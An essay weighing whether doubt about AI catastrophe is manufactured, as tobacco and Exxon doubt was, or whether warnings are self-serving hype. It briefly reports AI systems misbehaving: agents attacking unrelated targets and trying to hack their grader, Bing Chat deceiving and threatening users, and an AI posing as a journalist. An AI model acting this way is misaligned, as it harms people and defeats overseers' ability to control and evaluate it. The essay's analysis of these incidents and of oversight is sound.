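In January 1954 the committee ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. The committee told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to research the question. It then spent much of its money on other subjects. Its scientific head testified in 1960 that it had done no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

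R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, had better information about the dangers of smoking than it gave the public. In 1953 one of its chemists, Claude Teague, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. About a decade later his colleague Alan Rodgman called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" in an internal report. But in 1963 the company wrote to an elementary school teacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

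Some executives may have believed their own advertisement at first. A lawyer for the industry recalled that many officials in 1953 expected later research to clear cigarettes. The industry's later papers make it harder to believe that executives were still sincere. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described its strategy of the past two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

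Federal law first required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965, eleven years after the Frank Statement. The companies kept publicly disputing the link between smoking and disease until 1999. In August 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major cigarette makers guilty of civil fraud and racketeering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She ordered them to publish corrections, but they appealed, and the corrections did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

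Nobody can say how many of those years were due to the campaign, since cigarettes were popular and would have had defenders in Congress anyway. Preemption also contributed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, notes that weak federal rules on tobacco overrode stronger efforts by the states.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

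Oil companies later used a similar method against climate science, and researchers have compared what Exxon knew privately with the doubt it expressed publicly. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. It identified 16 temperature projections, dated from 1977 to 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists did. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models.

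Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies. Anyone can check their comparison against public temperature records.

Exxon could truthfully say that its projections were uncertain by about 21% either way. It deceived the public by expressing much more doubt than its scientists had in private. Manufactured doubt can usefully be defined as this kind of exaggeration. By that definition, someone who sincerely says "we don't know" is not manufacturing doubt, even if the statement helps an industry.

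### Baum's warning about doubt over AI

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could be used for political ends. He separated intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the question, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else. One statement can serve both purposes. Because the distinction concerns motives, a politicised doubt can still be correct. Baum took no side on whether superintelligence was possible or dangerous.

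In 2018 he found only hints of politicised scepticism. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's funding, which Britain had cut sharply in 1973 after early promises were not met. Executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg also sounded doubtful when Facebook had reasons to fear regulation. But in a survey of 45 projects working towards human-level AI, only two dismissed concern about the risks.

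Baum nevertheless expected that politicised doubt, if it came, would be unusually effective. He gave four reasons:

- The experts best placed to judge the danger are the people building the technology, and they and their employers have an incentive to avoid restrictions. He compares this to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco whether it causes cancer.
- Many academic computer scientists already doubted superintelligence without any payment from industry. The public would find them more credible for that, and other people could put their honest doubts to dishonest use.
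- The uncertainty is very hard to resolve. Climate science rests on physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory, while there is no such basic theory of intelligence, and building a superintelligence to test it might itself be a catastrophe.
- Companies such as Facebook and Google control much of what people read, an advantage that tobacco and oil companies never had.

By 2026 the first of these had partly reversed, since many of the experts who build AI were warning the public. The fourth is also less clear than it looked, since the debate over Coxon's resignation took place on X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had backed a slowdown. Baum's point about unresolvable uncertainty has held up best. Baum argues that this kind of doubt can last for decades whether or not it is justified, so legislators can learn very little from its persistence. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, use the same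 uncertainty to argue against restrictions.

Baum also foresaw that AI companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. He compared this to "greenwashing", in which a company advertises its care for the environment. Tobacco companies did something similar with voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew these agreements did not work. The industry promoted them anyway to prevent compulsory rules and gain access to governments.

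The voluntary accord of September 2026 resembles those agreements, though no document shows that the AI companies think it is useless. Baum's two predictions are also hard to use as a test. If a company can play down the danger or talk it up to avoid regulation, its motives can't be inferred from its public position.

### How a high standard of evidence leaves risks out

Casper and colleagues, computer scientists at MIT and the Montreal institute Mila, wrote their paper in February 2025, after opponents of SB 1047 had called for evidence-based policy. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the existing evidence about AI is a skewed sample of what a legislator would want, so acting only on what is already known means neglecting some dangers.

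Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published what had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but it may still describe people from that group in subtly different terms. A policy that relied on testing for insults would miss those differences.

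A system's record of working safely may be a poor guide to a disaster that has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. This example supports a narrower lesson than Casper and colleagues draw from it. Because the warnings existed before the explosion, it is a reason to take evidence about how a system could fail seriously before anyone dies. It offers less help with a danger when nobody can describe how it would happen.

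They also worry about who produces the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Industry money leaves outsiders dependent on what the companies decide to study and release. It does not necessarily make research more reassuring, and some of the most alarming results about AI come from company laboratories.

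The most pointed part of the paper is a quiz in which readers see three quotations with the subject removed and must guess who was talking about AI. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time" in 1990. In the third, from a 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised SB 1047 for its emphasis on hypothetical risks.

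The quotations do sound alike, but this is weak evidence of a shared strategy, because honest people use the same words. Someone who asked for better evidence about the population bomb in 1970 would have sounded just like Singer, and would have been right. The tobacco companies' internal documents discredit their demand for proof, and a quiz about wording cannot provide that kind of evidence about AI.

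### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues make proposals that don't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making companies disclose information.

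They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments could set up institutes to study AI, and they could make developers register their most capable models, assess the risks, let an independent party do the same, and report serious incidents. Other goals include protection for whistleblowers, labels on AI-generated content and documents that explain how a developer would shut a system down. Casper and colleagues then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. Their entries, as of February 2025, add up as follows:

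| | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

These totals include proposals that had not become law, among them all of Brazil's entries and both American entries in the middle column. They exclude state laws, and California has since enacted several of the 15 through SB 53.

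The table measures a country's rules rather than how much its government knows. Britain gets one point for its AI Security Institute, but a good institute that tests models could teach a government more than many unread reports. Still, the table shows that a country could do a lot to collect evidence before it had to settle any argument about extinction.

The goal of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors appears nowhere, even in part. Such comparisons would make it easier to sue a company with unusually poor practices. Casper and colleagues count this as a process rule, but it would be expensive for a company that lost such a case. They reply to developers who object to the burden that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do much of what the list requires, which is true of risk assessments but not of these court comparisons.

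Others may object that the information process rules produce will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a strong reply to a legislator, though less reassuring to a company, whose opponents may quote one worried email out of a thousand. The company's discomfort is a drawback to weigh, but usually a small one when a rule requires only a form or a report.

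### The defence of evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues criticise, among others, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 15 other researchers, who published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in 2024. The 17 researchers wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", meaning measures that would impose a lot and be hard to reverse, but they did not ask that all regulation wait for proof. They also called for research into AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools. If a search engine already gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

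Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones too vague to guide anyone, and warn that people could use such language to stall regulation. They also point out that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. In October 2024 the 17 added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers should have known about these ties from the start, since a future AI law could affect those companies. All 17 restated their case with three new co-authors in July 2025, and this time they listed company positions.

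The California report best shows what this group counts as evidence, because Bommasani was one of its two lead writers and Fei-Fei Li, one of the five, was one of its three leaders. Bommasani and colleagues reject the idea that a government must wait for observed harm. They write that people could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode. They accept simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past cases as evidence, and they recommend disclosure rules, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. Casper and colleagues' list also includes these measures. The California recommendations are a reason to doubt that the first article was meant to delay regulation.

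The report also includes an example of harmful delay that involved no deceit. Academics were writing about weak security on computer networks by 1976, when one article counted 339 computer-related crimes from a single year. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of his control and reached 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers dealt with such incidents one at a time without changing the basic design, and many of the flaws remained when the internet became a commercial network. The case for acting early can therefore hold even if every sceptic about AI is sincere.

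The remaining disagreement is about expensive or restrictive laws. The International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" applies to these laws, because passing them early may waste effort and passing them late may leave people unprotected.

### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

Tobacco companies denied findings that outside scientists had already reached. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco toured the United States and Canada to meet researchers inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. The researchers had patient data to support this.

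Casper and colleagues compare the present with tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported on the hazards of smoking, and by 1985 Exxon had years of projections in its files. Researchers have nothing like that for AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent is a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, which *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites. In 2024 over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. That is close to agreement that the subject deserves work, and a company that dismissed the danger as science fiction would be at odds with most of the field. But the researchers surveyed are mostly guessing about the risk.

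Many doubters also have no known tie to the industry, and some, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, support rules that companies dislike. Baum anticipated such honest doubts and warned that lobbyists could use them. If lobbyists do so, they are acting politically, and the academics they quote are not to blame.

AI companies differ from cigarette makers most in their behaviour. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, while AI executives announce that their products could end civilisation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he suspects a different trick, using talk of the future to distract from present harms. He adds that technology companies do follow the tobacco method on other subjects. In court in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued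 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

The comparison fits investors and chipmakers better than it fits Anthropic, since they may lose more from a slowdown than they would gain from seeming responsible. That gives them a motive to manufacture doubt, but the motive alone doesn't show that they have done so.

### What would show manufactured doubt

The tobacco and Exxon cases suggest two kinds of proof: internal documents that contradict a company's public statements, and secret payments to people who present themselves as independent skeptics.

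No internal documents have come to light showing that an AI company's scientists treated a catastrophic risk as established while its executives denied it. Some companies publish the kind of finding that R.J. Reynolds kept in its files. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as Bommasani and colleagues recount.

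The absence of incriminating documents is only mildly reassuring. Whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed the tobacco documents decades after they were written. Companies have also learned from such cases. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns firms against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may read it to a jury. A careful company might leave no memo to find, which is another argument for requiring developers to document risks.

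There is better evidence of hidden payment. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the pro-industry campaign group Leading the Future, was behind influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram that did not disclose who had paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says that OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fund the network, and describes the content as pro-industry talking points. The secrecy resembles the tobacco industry's methods, but praising AI or light regulation is different from casting doubt on catastrophic risk.

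A second case is less clear. In February 2026 an AI program posing as a journalist called Michael Chen emailed PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, reporters at the newsletter Model Republic concluded that software had written nearly everything on Chen's news site, Acutus, and that the site's ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. If a company did secretly pay for such a site, that would be close to the tobacco industry's use of front groups. But the finding about ownership is tentative, and PauseAI was one of the site's targets.

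Model Republic also studied the reaction to Coxon's resignation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that had attacked people who warn about AI. The accounts that wrote and spread the attacks included industry-funded political groups, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House. Johnston acknowledges that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily. He found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so his figures cannot show what share of all scepticism comes from industry. When an investment firm lobbies against regulation under its own name, anyone can also take its interest into account and discount its arguments.

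The same tests apply to people who warn about AI risk. ControlAI, a group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, pays video creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026. *The Influence Machine* reports that Public First Action, which supports politicians who favour AI safety laws, does not name all of its donors.

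In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of philanthropists (Fortune, 2025). That spending shows that a few rich people have had a large influence on the debate. To show that the alarm was manufactured, Sacks would need proof, as Kessler had in the tobacco case, that the people paying for the message did not believe it.

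## The case that the warnings are hype that serves large AI companies

On 14 October 2025, a month before he blamed donors for the public's distrust of AI, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the attack "perplexing".

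People who call the warnings hype usually make one of three accusations. Some, like Sacks, think that frightened legislators will pass rules that only large companies can afford. Others think the warnings advertise the technology's power, since an AI that could kill everyone would surely be able to do a firm's office work. Critics of AI's present harms often add that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Alexander, who rejects all three accusations, considers the first the most popular. Each accusation implies different behaviour, so each needs a separate test.

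### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, explained the alarm about AI with an economist's phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen argued that people who sincerely worry about AI provide moral cover for executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complained that year that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open models.

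If this accusation is right, a company that warns about AI should specifically favour rules with a high fixed cost and resist exemptions for small developers. The licensing scheme Altman proposed to Congress in 2023 comes close to this. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that if companies needed a government licence before they could train an advanced model, small businesses and open-source developers would struggle to compete with large ones.

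SB 53, the California law that seems to have prompted Sacks's attack, fits the accusation badly because it mainly binds the biggest developers, which raises Anthropic's costs and leaves small start-ups alone. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine.

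Sacks could answer that a different law in every state would burden small firms even if each law were mild. Clark partly agreed, saying that a single federal standard would be better and that Anthropic had backed the state bill only because Congress had made no progress. One bill is too little to judge what the companies want, and their record across many bills is a better test.

### Danger as an advertisement

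Jensen Huang made the best-known version of the second accusation while talking about alarm over cybersecurity, which brings business to firms that sell defences. He spoke of creating demand by creating a problem, and added that any seller would like customers to be "hysterical about their product" and queue to buy it. He did not extend the suspicion to everyone who warns about AI. Scribner reports that he praised Jacob Coxon's "great courage" in speaking up about Anthropic and said people should take whistleblowers seriously.

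In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that stories about superintelligence justify enormous valuations for companies that have yet to show they can reliably support themselves. Investors have less reason to ask about next year's earnings if they believe a company is building humanity's last invention. He thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. It is a reasonable account of the excitement, because investors' hopes and other people's fears both rest on the belief that AI will become extremely powerful.

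The companies' own admissions weaken the accusation. In his September essay, Amodei describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Sellers don't usually advertise such behavior, because even a customer who likes to hear that a model can break into a computer network has no reason to want one that breaks into networks nobody asked it to touch. An investor, though, might notice only the evidence that the models are powerful.

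When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their words for the press (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). If the fear were a sales pitch, one would expect the opposite. The post is one former employee's account, and nobody outside the companies can check it. But Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

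### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan's main complaint is that the debate over whether a future AI might eliminate humanity distracts people from the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements software already dictates. He says it also distracts them from the workers, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He believes the distraction is deliberate. In discussing how people judge extreme risks, *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that similarly called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

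O'Sullivan cites government actions as evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest requirements on developers of very large models, and Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. His third example, the European Union's AI Act, is weaker. He concedes that the Act regulates present harms and complains only that it also has a section on future ones, so it is not clear evidence that legislators were distracted from either.

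O'Shaughnessy gives a better example, Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress. Altman talked about the possible effects of systems that OpenAI might never build, and said that his licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He gave little answer to questions about privacy and copyright, which mattered to OpenAI's profits. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year covered only models more powerful than any then in existence, and included little about the reliability of products already on sale. In both cases one can identify what was left out and which companies gained from the omission.

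*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, comes to the opposite conclusion about the debate as a whole. It breaks the accusation into premises and finds most of them unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. This weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it, since attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no way to test that.

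### What headlines about extinction do to readers

It is easier to test whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

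Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that no group's would sound more sensational than another's. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

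The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
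| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few P values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the values upwards.

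Only one of the seven changes is a fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as we would expect if the accusation were true, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted P value was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely among Americans. The evidence is weaker for British readers, because they made up half of the second sample and none of the third.

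Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes people forget about deepfakes and lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such articles for years, since each participant read five headlines once.

The experiments are also limited evidence about legislatures. A participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a Senate committee has a limited number of days for hearings and must choose which dangers to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The Altman hearing is still better evidence about legislatures, and it suggests that a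 witness can change the subject if the committee lets him.

### Amodei's plan to slow AI down

Amodei's September 2026 essay is the best place to test the suspicion of self-interest, because he makes specific requests in it. He gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and he feared that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the Hugging Face break-in.

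He also explains why he did not support a pause when others first proposed one in 2023. He thought there was nothing useful to do with the extra time, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine" for such research, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models, but would have to take enough time to make them safe.

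The plan has three steps, though Amodei does not insist on the order. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where such agreements would raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

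In his November follow-up, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and outlined a law based on similar ideas. Anthropic hopes to set an example that others copy, which he calls a "race to the top". He thinks this works better when Anthropic leads, but acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His theory may be true, but it is also convenient for a chief executive, because it implies that almost anything that helps Anthropic win customers also helps make AI safe.

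### Sincere and self-serving at once

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, which he does not believe of Altman or Musk, but he objects that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay. Karpf also points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In Andreessen's terms, Amodei would be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

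Amodei writes openly that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on its design. A limit on how fast each company may improve its models tends to keep the leader in front, while a ceiling on how capable any model may be stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. The law Amodei outlined in November includes "speed limits", which sound like the first kind. A legislator who shares Karpf's suspicion could ask him whether he would also accept a ceiling.

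Other critics saw a commercial advantage in slowing down. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If that is right, a slowdown would save the companies money at a convenient time. But a year earlier, O'Sullivan had attributed the race itself to the profits it promised. Critics have now explained both speeding up and slowing down by self-interest, and they could explain stopping the same way. The accusation can only be tested if somebody says in advance what an unselfish company would do.

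The most obvious way for a company to show that its warnings are sincere is to give up money. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he is not a neutral judge. Letting in outside evaluators before other companies have to is also a sacrifice, but only if the evaluators can cause the company real trouble.

### Who would pay the evaluators

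Karpf doubts that they can. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills would either earn far less than the people they were checking or earn similar sums, which he expects would come from people with money in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, an energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm it paid to audit its books. Arthur Andersen approved the books until Enron collapsed in 2001.

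Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". If Anthropic can end METR's role over a harsh report, METR has a reason to soften its findings.

Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world". O'Sullivan writes that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, paid for much of the research on AI safety, and that the movement encouraged its members to take jobs in government and at the leading AI companies. The evaluators, the people they evaluate and some of the officials who read the reports may therefore have the same friends and funders.

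This problem differs from dependence on Anthropic, and it would not necessarily make evaluators lenient. People who fear extinction may be very hard on a company that seems careless. They are less likely to ask whether extinction is what they should be looking for, or to spend time on the warehouse workers O'Sullivan writes about. METR has shown that it can embarrass a company. Amodei's description of the OpenAI agents as something like a "fanatically devoted collective" links to METR's investigation of the break-in. But that incident was already public, and investigating it was easier than reporting a problem that only the company and its evaluators know about.

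A law could deal with part of this by having a regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the companies, so that Anthropic could not underpay or remove them. Anthropic would lose some control, so we could learn more about its motives from its reaction to such a proposal than from its essay.

### Are independent experts as worried?

Alexander mostly answers the claim that the companies made up the danger, which is cruder than Karpf's objection. He argues that AI experts without company ties are just as worried as those with them. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn the public, putting the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Bengio also turned to campaigning. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company,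 which is not quite right about Hinton, who had just left one. Hinton's case is better evidence that people keep warning after the industry stops paying them.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. People rarely risk that much money to promote a company they no longer work for.

Alexander's figures for the wider field come from the 2024 survey, in which over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. The previous round, in October 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least 10%,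 depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 figure may therefore reflect a small rise in concern or just different wording.

The most general version of the 2023 question asked how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. "Half of AI researchers see a 10% risk" and "the typical AI researcher says 5%" both come from this series of surveys, and advocates tend to quote whichever they prefer.

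### Criticism of the survey

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so critics suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. Self-selection can have a large effect. The paper on the Harvard event reports that the audience, who had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the end of humanity, answered a similar question before the event began. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers.

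Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants so that less interested people would answer too. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to have joined the survey out of passion for it.

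If people who have barely thought about the question give the same number as everyone else, the number can't depend much on careful thought. Respondents may also write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", since few of them have practice with small probabilities. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough and defends them mainly as proof that worry about AI is common among the people who study it, which many had denied.

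Another objection is that the survey's funders might want alarming results. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. That is only partly reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because funders like the results. Her stronger point is that much of the money goes to the respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspect.

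Alexander's argument works even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they are sincere and come from people who would not profit from a scare. The *FAQ* has better evidence for this than he uses. In 2023, researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%. This shows that the worry is not confined to company staff, though it does not prove that the two groups are equally worried. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also the same in 2016 as in 2023, so the opinion predates Anthropic and the money made from ChatGPT, and the companies' publicity cannot have caused it.

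Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier model development. Amodei's proposal is therefore not eccentric in his field, though many researchers who want a slowdown may want a different one from his.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

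Alexander's second argument is that the people who now run AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had anything to sell. He found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 interview, while employed at OpenAI, Amodei said that he mainly worked on safety and hoped to get competing organisations to cooperate, which is recognisably the same idea as the September 2026 plan.

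Those records are evidence against the claim that Amodei invented his fears to sell Anthropic's products. They don't undermine Karpf's argument, because Karpf already believes that Amodei is sincere. A person can worry about a danger for thirteen years and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the remedies his company can most easily accept.

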